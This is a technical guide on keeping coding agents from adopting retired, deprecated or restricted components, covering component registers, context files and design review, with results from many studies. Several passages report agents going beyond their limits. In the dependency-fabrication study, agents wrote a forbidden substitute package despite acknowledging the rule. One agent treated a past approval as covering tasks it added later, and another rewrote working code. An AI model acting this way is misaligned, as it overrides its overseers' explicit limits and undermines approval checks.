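| With visible signs of a coding agent | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Other commits | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

This difference is not statistically significant. Comparing commits within the same projects, the researchers estimated that the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. Agents might therefore break rules slightly less often than people, or far more often. Only two of the 29 commits that removed violations were agent-assisted, compared with about seven expected if agents and people removed them at equal rates. The researchers estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to detect a difference as large as the one in the table.

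Some of the other commits probably involved agents too, because not every agent leaves a visible sign. The low rates apply only where someone had written down a rule, and only to imports. A direct network call to the old sign-in service, for example, would not count.

### Restricted APIs that an agent can reach

Ghimire and Damian excluded tests and examples from their check because such rules usually concern production code. An agent working out how to call a service may still read those files. In the expenses company, a test for the payroll program might contain a sample reply from the salary API, including a field for pay grade. The agent could learn the API's format from that reply, but not that the company reserves the API for the payroll team.

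The agent could then call the API to see whether it works. A coding agent often runs with the access of the developer who started it, so a login requirement might not stop it. If that developer also worked on payroll, the call would succeed. The salary API would then look to the agent like a well-documented and tested source for the information it needs.

No study appears to have measured how often coding agents adopt a legacy sign-in service or use a restricted API. Public code is a poor source of evidence because companies usually keep their access policies and their plans for retiring systems private. A company could make its own estimate by giving agents a copy of a real project that contains both an approved and a retired service, and counting how often they choose the retired one.

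Some restrictions come from law. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, use it only in ways compatible with those purposes, and limit it to what they need. The payroll team collects pay grades to pay people. Using them to set expense limits may be lawful if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, such as the connection between the two purposes and the consequences for the people concerned.

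Somebody has to make that judgement, and the agent skipped it by treating the pay grade as ordinary input. A person who considered the question might find a better design, such as having the payroll team supply each employee's claim limit so that the expenses service never receives or stores a pay grade.

Platform owners also impose restrictions. Apple requires apps in its App Store to declare an approved reason for using certain functions, including those that read how much free storage a device has. An app may check for enough space before saving a file, but it may not use the same figure to help identify the device. The code that reads the figure can be identical in both cases, so a list that marks each API only as allowed or forbidden cannot express the rule.

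## Deciding which components are allowed and telling the agent

At the company in the expenses example, the identity team knows that the old sign-in service is closing, the web team knows about the ban on Moment.js, and the payroll team knows who may call its salary API. The agent that drafted the design had none of this information. A component register collects it in one list that gives the status, permitted uses and replacement for each package and internal service.

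### What an entry contains

A useful entry has seven fields, which the company might fill in as follows for its three components. The addresses, dates and job titles are fictional, but both date libraries are real.

| Field | Old sign-in service | Moment.js | Salary API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | `login-old.corp.example` and the client package `corp-login` | `pkg:npm/moment`, all versions | `payroll.corp.example/v2/salaries` |
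| Status | Legacy | Deprecated and disallowed | Current but restricted |
| Permitted uses | Applications that already used it on 1 January 2026 | Bug fixes in applications that already use it | Paying employees, through the payroll team's own program |
| Reason | The company is closing it, and it cannot ask for a code from a phone | Its maintainers add no features and discourage new use | The company collected this personal data to pay people |
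| Replacement | `login.corp.example`, after registering with the identity team | `pkg:npm/luxon` | The payroll team's claim-limit lookup, which returns a limit but no pay grade |
| End date | Switch-off on 30 June 2027 | Existing uses end by 31 December 2027 | None, but the payroll team reviews the entry every January |
| Who can grant an exception | Head of identity | Lead of the web platform team | Head of payroll, with the data protection officer |

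`pkg:npm/moment` is a package URL, a standard notation that combines a registry with the package's name in that registry, so a program can match it exactly. It does not cover `moment-timezone`, a separate package that installs Moment.js as a dependency, so the company needs another entry for that package. The identifier for an internal service should include every way code can reach the service. For the old sign-in service, these are a network address and a client package.

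The permitted-uses field helps keep an agent from replacing code it should leave alone. An agent fixing a bug in the old travel-booking application might read "legacy" as an instruction to replace the application's sign-in code. Codex CLI made a similar mistake in Xu and Wu's experiment when it rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. The field also covers the salary API, which is allowed for one purpose and forbidden for others.

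A ban works badly if the team cannot get the replacement. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) quotes the logs of two runs in which agents lacked a package that a project required and had instructions not to create a substitute. Both agents acknowledged the rule but wrote a substitute anyway, and one reasoned that it was "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". If the payroll team has not built its claim-limit lookup yet, the company should say so in the entry and tell agents to stop and ask.

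### Allow lists, ban lists and rules for a purpose

The shortest register lists only what the company bans. An agent may then use anything else, including a package whose name a model invented and an attacker has since published under that name. With an allow list, an agent may use only what somebody has approved. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, recommends an internal allow list of packages. But people have to review each request, and if they are slow, an agent may write its own code instead.

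Neither list would expose a home-made password system built on approved libraries. The company also needs a rule that states what to use for a particular purpose, such as "to identify employees, use `login.corp.example` and nothing else".

| What the design contains | Ban list | Allow list | Rule for a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment.js | Caught | Caught | Caught if there is a rule for handling dates |
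| A package nobody has reviewed | Missed | Caught | Caught if there is a rule for its purpose |
| Home-made password code | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The salary API, used to set claim limits | Caught if the entry covers this use | Caught if the entry limits its uses | Caught if there is a rule for pay data |

A company could combine all three, with purpose rules for the few functions where home-made code is dangerous, such as sign-in and encryption, and an allow list for packages. It would still need explicit bans on disallowed components that its existing code uses, because agents will find and copy them.

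No experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of list yet. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a plan to do so with Claude Code and Codex on five projects, each in Python and JavaScript. The study will also compare prohibitions with preferences, and check whether agents tell the user about the libraries they add. Until then, the best evidence is the PinTrace test, where models largely ignored an instruction to avoid vulnerable versions but copied safe ones from a list. This favours entries that name what to use as well as what to avoid.

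### Reasons for a ban

The reason for a ban affects how much it should cover and when it can end. A vulnerability usually justifies banning only the affected versions, such as releases of the cryptography library before 42.0.0. When maintainers stop supporting a package, the ban should cover every version and stay in place unless someone else takes over maintaining it.

A licence may rule out a component in one product but not another. The GNU Affero General Public License, for example, requires a company that modifies a program and lets others use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. Many companies would accept that for some tools but not for their main product. A contract can also rule out a component, for instance by forbidding a company to send a customer's data to a particular supplier. This ban ends with the contract.

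Legal restrictions differ from other restrictions because nobody in the company can waive them. The person named in the salary API's entry can decide whether a new use of pay data is lawful, but cannot permit an unlawful use.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that those components do not compromise the product's security (Article 13(5)). This duty expressly covers free and open-source components. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it. The amount of checking depends on the risk.

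Other duties in the Act create more work for a manufacturer that chooses a component poorly. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and fix the problem in its own product. It must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years, so if it adopts a library whose maintainers have already stopped work, it may have to write the fixes itself. It must also keep a machine-readable list of components that covers at least the direct dependencies.

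The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the due diligence duty applies from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then come under that duty only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

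An expenses service that a company writes only for its own staff would normally fall outside the Act, because the company does not place it on the market. If the company sold the program in the EU, it would need evidence that somebody had checked each component, including those an agent chose. The register is a good place to keep that evidence.

### Where the agent reads the rules

Someone still has to give the agent the register, preferably before it writes the design. There are several ways to do this.

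| Route | When the agent reads the rules | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file, such as `AGENTS.md` | At the start of every session | A few rules that matter in most tasks | Every task pays for the extra text |
| Spec Kit's constitution | While it plans, and when it compares the plan with other documents | Rules that every design must meet | It affects only work done through Spec Kit |
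| Kiro's steering files | In every session, or when it works on matching files | Rules for one part of a project | A rule tied to code files may not load while the agent writes a design |
| Architecture decision records | When it opens them | Reasons and rejected alternatives | Old decisions stay beside the ones that replaced them |
| Live lookup | When it asks | Large registers and facts that change | The agent may not ask |

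Context files are by far the most common way to configure coding agents. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found eight configuration methods across 2,853 GitHub repositories, and context files were often the only one a repository used.

Spec Kit's constitution is the best placed to catch an unwanted component in a design, because the standard plan template has a "Constitution Check" section that the agent must complete before it starts research and again after it writes the design. However, the agent checks its own work, so the section is more a reminder than an independent check.

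An architecture decision record is a short dated note of a design decision, its reasons and its alternatives. An engineer in 2029 could read one to learn why the company chose Luxon. These records are less useful as a list of current rules, because an agent may open the 2014 record of the decision to use Moment.js and never reach the later one. In their review, Ghimire and Damian cite research by Su and colleagues, who found that language models are good at spotting violations of such records when the decision is visible in the code. Ghimire and Damian also note that decision records are rare in open-source projects.

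With live lookup, the agent queries a source as it works. A company could offer its register this way through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that checks each dependency against the public package registry, blocks outdated versions and tells the agent the latest release. Because the system checks the public registry rather than the company's register, it would accept the newest version of Moment.js despite the company's ban.

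Copies of the rules tend to go out of date whichever route a company uses. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Even a well-maintained project can fall behind. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a popular interface library, an instruction file for agents wrongly listed version 18 for 13 days, with an instruction to skip the newer patterns.

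A company can reduce this risk by keeping one register and generating the text of context files, constitutions and steering files from it. Each project would receive only the entries it is likely to need. OWASP also advises reviewing changes to such files as carefully as changes to the build system, and not letting agents edit their own rules without approval.

### Whether agents look up policies and follow them

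Large companies often have too many rules to fit in a context file, so they keep the rules elsewhere and tell the agent where to find them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (October 2026), Dang, Goh and colleagues tested this arrangement with a benchmark called SWE-CC.

The researchers had a language model extract the rules for contributors from the documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, including Django and matplotlib. They kept 823 mandatory rules that a program could check. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Two experienced engineers reviewed 150 of the programs that check these rules and accepted 87.2%. By the researchers' count, 64% of the checks only approximate their rule, so some of the recorded violations are probably wrong.

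Agents then received 500 tasks based on real bugs, and for each one they had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a pull request. Four models attempted every task with two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In the first setting, the prompt included the web address of the project's policies and an instruction to consult them before starting. In the second, the rules were in a local file, and the prompt included an instruction to read it.

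In the first setting, the agents fixed the bug in about 83% of runs but violated 43.1% of the applicable policies. They tried to open the policy documents in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the agent program cut off long output or the agent mishandled unusual characters. GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenHands tried in 75.6% of runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6%, so one agent's rate does not reliably predict another's.

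When the rules were in a local file, the agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but the share of rules they followed rose by only 8.75 percentage points. They still broke about a third of the rules that applied. The gain varied greatly by type of rule, as the results for OpenHands show.

| Type of policy | Number | Followed when the agent had to find the rules | Followed with the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
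| Documentation and code descriptions | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Pull request and release details | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Code quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% |

Two thirds of the policies in SWE-CC concern documentation, style or tests, and no category covers choosing components. SWE-CC therefore does not directly measure how often an agent would obey a ban on Moment.js.

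Such a ban most resembles the commit conventions, because both are short, exact and impossible for an agent to guess from general good practice. Django, for instance, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. It is encouraging that agents followed these conventions at a high rate once they had them. But the rules on AI-assisted contributions are also specific to each project, and agents broke most of them even when they had the file.

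The weak point in the first setting was that agents did not look things up. They would probably not follow a link to the component register in a prompt either, so the few rules that could cause serious damage if broken should be in text that the agent receives automatically.

### What trials of context files measured

Context files solve the problem of finding the rules, but controlled trials have found little benefit from them. Most of those trials measured whether agents completed their tasks. A ban on Moment.js isn't meant to improve task completion, so such a trial could find no benefit even if every agent obeyed the ban.

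In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Context files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), while files generated by the agents lowered it by about 2%. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Across the study, context files raised running costs by more than 20% on average.

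Part of the extra cost came from the agents following the files' instructions, for example by running more tests. This seems to conflict with SWE-CC, but the two studies tested different things. The developers' files averaged 641 words and reached the model automatically, while an SWE-CC project could have more than 160 separate policies. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent would not find in the project's other documentation, and a component ban fits that description.

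A smaller trial suggests why task success barely changes. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three runs per task under each of three conditions: no context file, the full file, and pages the agent could open when needed. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents had made coding mistakes that no fact in a context file would have helped them avoid. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect from context files.

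One specific instruction did seem to change how Claude Code worked. When a project's context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 times without the file. This result comes from only a few tasks, but it supports the finding that agents act on concrete instructions even when their success rate stays the same.

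### The case for prohibitions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that "do not" rules help most. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it had previously solved in some attempts but not others. It solved 50.0% without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with each of seven sets of rules. Rules picked at random from public repositories did as well as rules the researchers chose carefully.

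The researchers then tested 18 rules on 35 tasks by removing them one at a time. Removing any of three rules lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not add new dependencies, and do not touch unrelated files. Removing any of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four were positive instructions, such as "follow code style". The remaining 11 made little difference.

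This is weak evidence for writing component rules as bans. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect by itself, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. All three helpful rules also limit the size of a change, which may matter more than the negative wording. The researchers counted fixed bugs, so the result does not show whether the agent added fewer dependencies.

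Chance also had a large effect. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, Claude Code solved 60.3% with no rules, ten points more than in the first. It solved 66.7% with 50 rules, so adding rules did not appear to make it worse at fixing bugs.

Agents may also follow prohibitions less reliably in long sessions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared how well eight models followed prohibitions and positive instructions as conversations grew longer. The models always or almost always followed the positive instructions, but they broke a rule against bullet points more often later in the conversation. A component entry can use both kinds of rule by banning Moment.js and telling the agent to use Luxon instead.

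### When requirements accumulate

Some component rules require a particular technology, which can make the task harder. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service for a publishing site from an empty folder, with up to three extra requirements: a layered code structure, a particular database, and a particular library for working with the database. They used 291 checks to test whether the service behaved correctly.

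The eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well without the extra requirements scored 30 percentage points lower on average when all three applied. GPT-5.2, for instance, passed 78.2% of checks without them and 48.0% with them. Dente and colleagues estimated the effect of each requirement by comparing pairs of tasks that differed only in that requirement.

| Requirement | Average change in checks passed |
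|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server | −19.3 points |
| SQLite, a database stored in a single file | −14.3 points |
| Layered code structure | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy, a Python library for databases | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize, a JavaScript library for databases | −0.6 points |

The agents rarely ignored the requirements. For one model that the researchers studied closely, breaking a requirement was the main cause of only 1% of failed runs. Much more often, the agent used the required database but got the queries wrong. Part of the loss probably comes from having a database at all, since an agent without that requirement could keep its data in memory. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may lose less.

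The difference between the databases and the libraries matters most for a component register. Once a database was required, also naming the library made the results almost no worse. Telling an agent to use Luxon instead of Moment.js is a similarly small demand. Requiring an internal sign-in service that was not in any model's training data is a larger one, so the service's register entry should link to a working example and current documentation.

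### Making a rule easier to follow

The register's table suits people and programs, but an agent needs an instruction. *AgentGuard* (2026) turns agents' past mistakes into rules with five parts: when the rule applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work at which it applies. Written this way, with the reason added, the entry for Moment.js becomes:

> When a design or manifest needs a date library, use `luxon`, not `moment` or `moment-timezone`, because `moment`'s maintainers discourage new use. This rule does not apply to bug fixes in applications that already use `moment`. If `luxon` cannot do the job, stop and ask the web platform team.

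*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions, uses only rules narrow enough for a judge to mark as passed, failed or not applicable. A company could write the rules in its register to the same standard, which would also make them easier to turn into automatic checks.

Most projects don't give the reason for a rule. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave none. No trial seems to have tested whether giving a reason makes an agent more likely to follow the rule, but a reason does help the agent or a reviewer judge cases that the rule's author did not foresee. The exception likewise helps them decide how to treat older files that still use Moment.js.

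According to Ghimire and Damian, McMillan (2026) found in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that agents followed a context file less well as a session went on, but that the file's structure made no difference to how well they followed it. An organisation's own rules are especially easy to lose when the agent software compacts a long session by replacing earlier messages with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models and found that compaction raised violations of a rule against emailing outside addresses by 62 percentage points, compared with 14 points for a rule against deleting data from a live database, which models tend to avoid anyway.

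The restriction on the salary API is the first kind of rule, because calling an internal service is normally harmless. If an engineer mentions it only once, at the start of a long session, the agent may no longer have it when it writes the design. It is safer to repeat the relevant entries in the instruction that starts the design stage.

Finally, the rules must not contradict each other. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a rules file in which two lines conflicted. One required agents to add a safeguard against repeated requests, and the other required them to follow the task exactly. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI added the safeguard, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The tests reflected Dhuri's reading of the two lines, so Codex CLI's choice was not clearly wrong, but it violated the tasks'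 requirements.

A component register can easily create such a clash. Many context files tell agents to reuse the libraries a project already has, which in an older project can include Moment.js. The sentence from Xu and Wu that gives existing code precedence would also override the ban on Moment.js. The company should therefore state in the same file that the register takes precedence over existing code when an agent chooses a component for new work.

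## Reviewing the design document before coding starts

A component register works only if somebody checks each design against it. The best time to check is after the agent has written the design and before it divides the work into tasks. In Kiro, this is the approval step between `design.md` and `tasks.md`, and in Spec Kit, it is right after the plan.

### The procedure

A reviewer can catch unwanted components without judging the whole design. The review needs a complete list of what the software will rely on and a decision about each item.

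1. List every component that the design names, including those in diagrams, sample code and settings.
2. List the choices that the design leaves unstated, using a fixed checklist that covers at least sign-in, permissions, storage, logging and encryption.
3. Resolve each item to an exact package version or network address, and find the team that owns it.
4. Compare each item and its intended use with the register.
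5. Replace anything the register rules out, or ask the approver named in the entry for an exception.
6. Record each decision, its reason and the version of the design it covers.
7. Repeat the comparison whenever the design or the register changes.

The second step needs the most care because reviewers easily overlook what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak tested research papers rather than designs, but the engineer in Datadog's test also approved plans that didn't mention who could open a document. A checklist makes such a gap visible as an empty row.

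The third step matters because a design may contain only the phrase "company sign-in", which could refer to either the old or the new service. The reviewer needs an address to tell them apart.

The approval record should name the version of the design it covers, because an agent may treat an approval as covering its later edits. Abdo and Brom's agent did this when it added tasks to a list they had already approved.

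### The expenses design after review

For the expenses service, the first step finds the old sign-in service, Moment.js and the salary API. The checklist adds four choices that the design did not mention. The finished table leaves out components that raised no questions.

| Item | In the design? | Exact identity | Owner | Register entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Yes | `login-old.corp.example` | Identity team | Legacy, closed to new applications | Use `login.corp.example` and register with the identity team |
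| Dates | Yes | `moment` 2.30.1 | Web platform team | Deprecated, and disallowed in new applications | Use `luxon`, and write its exact version into the design |
| Pay grade | Yes | `payroll.corp.example/v2/salaries` | Payroll team | Restricted to paying employees | Use the claim-limit lookup, since the head of payroll refused an exception |
| Receipt images | No | `files.corp.example` | Storage team | Allowed | Use it |
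| Logging | No | `logs.corp.example` | Operations team | Allowed, but not for personal data | Log claim numbers and leave out names |
| Encryption | No | `keys.corp.example` | Security team | Required for stored financial records | Encrypt claims and receipts |
| Who may open a receipt | No | Not a component | Finance manager | None | The employee, the approving managers and the auditors |

The pay grade took the most discussion. Nobody had asked for limits that vary by grade, so the reviewer first asked the finance manager whether the service needed them. A "no" would have removed the salary API from the design altogether. But the finance manager liked the idea and requested an exception, which went to the head of payroll and the data protection officer. The team recorded the outcome in an architecture decision record:

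> 14 January 2027. The expenses service gets each employee's claim limit from the payroll team's lookup. The first design called the salary API, which the company reserves for paying employees. The head of payroll and the data protection officer refused an exception because the service can work without pay grades. This decision covers version 3 of the design and needs review if the limits come to depend on anything else.

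### Dividing the work between scripts, models and people

A script should handle the checks that have an exact answer, since it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. A second model can read the prose that a script can't interpret. A person should decide whether a use is acceptable.

| Step | Who should do it | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| List named components | A script for package names and addresses, a model for prose and diagrams | Whether the model skipped or invented any |
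| List unstated choices | A model with a fixed checklist | Whether this project raises a choice that the checklist omits |
| Find version, address and owner | A script that queries the package registry and the company's list of services | Items with several possible matches |
| Compare with the register | A script for exact matches, a model for purposes | Whether the register permits the intended use |
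| Decide on exceptions | The approver in the register | Everything |
| Record the decision | A model drafts it and the approver confirms it | Whether the reason is the real one |
| Notice changes | A script that compares the new component list with the approved one | Rows that changed |

Ghimire and Damian divided the work in a similar way when they checked the rules in context files. Their program flagged 51 rules as broken, but 15 of these were false alarms. In those cases, the language model that prepared the rules for the program had misstated the original sentence or left out an exception. In a company, a script would repeat such a mistake in every design it checked, so a person should review the machine-readable form of each register entry before the script uses it.

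### How well models find violations

No study seems to have measured how well models compare a design with a component register. The nearest evidence is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could tell if code followed a project's decision records, using 980 records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, the models received the five pieces of code that seemed most relevant and judged whether the code complied, did not comply or was not enough to tell. The researchers then checked the answers for 305 decisions by hand.

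The four models were right 83% to 91% of the time. They caught 77% to 92% of the violations, and 75% to 93% of the violations they reported were real. The models were small (7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters), so current ones would probably do better.

The models had the most trouble with decisions that the code does not clearly show. Su and colleagues analysed 92 decisions that models had misjudged; 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, and 24 broad principles. Three of the four models recognised only 64% to 69% of the cases that could not be settled from the code, and gave a verdict on the rest anyway. The restriction on the salary API is likely to cause the same problem, because it depends on what a program will use the data for. A reviewing model should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", and a person should review those rows.

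Researchers have also tested AI on threat modelling, in which engineers work out from a design how someone could attack the system. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-5-based tool with Ericsson and gave it diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately vulnerable applications. Its best results covered 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for Microsoft's threat modelling tool.

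The 65 includes the combined output of two configurations, and the researchers did not count false alarms. The applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them. More documentation seemed to help the tool, which covered 46 of the larger application's 63 vulnerabilities from the diagram alone and 54 with further documents.

Other evidence on threat modelling is limited. In *Auspex* (2025), six of eight experts found an AI tool's threat scenarios realistic. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI in software security, found that only three dealt with planning, and concluded that their results may not apply widely.

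Models are better suited to some parts of design review than others. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu (2025) divided the work into 11 kinds of check in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*. They judged that general-purpose models could find ambiguous wording, inconsistencies and requirements that a later document had dropped, but that checking feasibility still needed an experienced engineer or a specially trained model. Their method worked best on short documents, which is another reason to have the model review a component table instead of the full design.

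### How people review long documents

No one appears to have measured how well people review long design documents written by AI. The closest comparison is with instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, because they are also prose that an agent will act on, and about a third of the changes to them show signs of AI authorship. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 71.9% of them, no reviewer made a substantive comment about the instructions. The share among all such pull requests is probably higher, because the sample included only those on which a person or bot other than the author had commented.

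In 69% of the pull requests, the instructions came with other files, most often code. Reviewers had to divide their attention, which is a reason to review a design separately, before any code exists.

Of the concerns people did raise, 24.6% were about missing or incorrect content, compared with 5.4% of those AI reviewers raised. AI reviewers commented far more on structure. Yang and colleagues then had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review 446 of the pull requests with access to the whole repository. The agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns people had raised.

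This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 77% to 92% that Su and colleagues found, because the tasks were very different. Their models checked one decision at a time. The agents in the newer study ran their products' standard review commands, with no list of what to look for, and scored only when they made the same point as an earlier reviewer. A reviewing model will probably do better if it is asked a specific question about each row of the component table than if it is asked to review the document.

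People also tire of reading. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". An AI review can give them even more to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, reports complaints that the AI reviews were too long and created extra work for authors and reviewers.

### Why a second model can miss the same mistake

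Models learn from much of the same text. If an agent chose Moment.js because thousands of tutorials use it, a reviewing model that learned from those tutorials may not flag the choice. Both models may also read the same outdated wiki page.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short Python functions. The reviewers found between 0% and 100% of them, depending on the model family and how much specialised knowledge a bug required. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method. In all five reviews of that function, the reviewer raised an assumption about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

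Using different models can help. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 errors, and the other systems found 22 that it missed. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) describes 1Password's tool for reviewing pull requests, which applies this idea in three stages. One model looks for possible problems, a second from another provider tries to disprove them, and a third decides. The second model sees each finding and the relevant code, but not the first model's reasoning. By contrast, the checking models in Su and colleagues' study could see the answers they were checking, which may be one reason they agreed so often.

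But switching to a model from another company does not supply missing facts, such as the ban on Moment.js. Someone still has to give the new model the register.

The reviewer's instructions can also weaken the check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check nine figures in each of several AI-written business briefs. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small experiment with one model, but it is a reason not to tell a reviewing agent that a design is nearly final or comes from a reliable source.

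### What error rates mean for reviewers' time

Suppose a company reviews 50 designs with 40 components each, and 3% of the 2,000 components are disallowed. A checker catches 90% of the disallowed components and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Disallowed components: 2,000 × 0.03 = 60
- Caught: 60 × 0.90 = 54, which leaves 6 missed
- False alarms: 1,940 × 0.05 = 97

The checker raises 151 flags, and only 54 of them (36%) are correct. Allowed components outnumber disallowed ones by about 32 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 25 hours to check them all, or half an hour per design. False alarms account for 16 of those hours.

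The 90% is an assumption, and a real checker may do much worse. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had already found and fixed. The best model found 57% of the vulnerabilities when given the pull requests that introduced them. The test covered only 40 cases and used code rather than design documents, but 57% is a plausible lower rate to try.

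| What changes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Time to check flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 6 | 97 | 36% | 25 hours |
| The checker wrongly flags 1% | 54 | 6 | 19 | 74% | 12 hours |
| The checker wrongly flags 10% | 54 | 6 | 194 | 22% | 41 hours |
| The checker catches 57% | 34 | 26 | 97 | 26% | 22 hours |
| 1% of components are disallowed | 18 | 2 | 99 | 15% | 20 hours |
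| 10% of components are disallowed | 180 | 20 | 90 | 67% | 45 hours |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% halves the work without losing any finds. The easiest way to do this is to use exact identifiers, because a script that searches for `pkg:npm/moment` will rarely flag anything else.

The fifth row shows that a larger share of flags are wrong once agents start to follow the register. If only 1% of components are disallowed, about six flags in seven are wrong, and reviewers may begin to dismiss them all. Breitenbach and Mishra (2026), in *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap*, warn that "false positives destroy trust faster than true positives build it".

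A second checker helps with the six missed components only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 90% of what the first one missed, an average of fewer than one remains undetected. If it overlooks the same things, it misses all six and may add false alarms.

### How companies review designs

*Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* (Pandey) describes a process at Salesforce in which agents must write a specification that lists assumptions and unresolved questions before they write code. An early version sent nearly every question to an engineer. The team then divided the questions into lookups, which an agent can answer from the code, documentation or project history, and judgements, which only a person can make.

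The agent must cite evidence from the repository for each step of its plan. A separate "Skeptic Agent" then looks for imagined dependencies, vague integration steps and missing tests. For one feature of a mobile app designer, the team had to answer only one question, which was whether removing a link to a data field should clear the whole value. The team's answer contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the specification and tests before coding continued.

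This process should catch an invented package, but it might well approve the retired sign-in service. A repository can contain evidence that the old service exists and works, and Salesforce's principle of "reuse before create" favours reusing it. Whether the company allows a component can also be looked up, but in the register rather than the code.

The Japanese software company Sansan uses a procedure closer to the one described here. One of its engineers built Hayami, an AI agent that checks design documents against more than 160 internal security guidelines, according to the company's technical blog (Sansan, 2026). When a developer requests a review in Slack, Hayami retrieves the design and the relevant guidelines and sends its analysis to the product security team, which verifies it. Hayami also helps decide which designs need a review.

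Judged against expert reviews, Hayami had 0% misses and 4.2% false alarms, while Amazon's AWS Security Agent had 4.8% misses and 23.0% false alarms. Each tool's misses, false alarms and accuracy add up to about 100%, so these figures appear to be shares of all checks and can't be used directly in the calculation above. Sansan does not say how many documents it used, and it had tuned Hayami for its own guidelines. It also found that Hayami did better on clearly structured documents.

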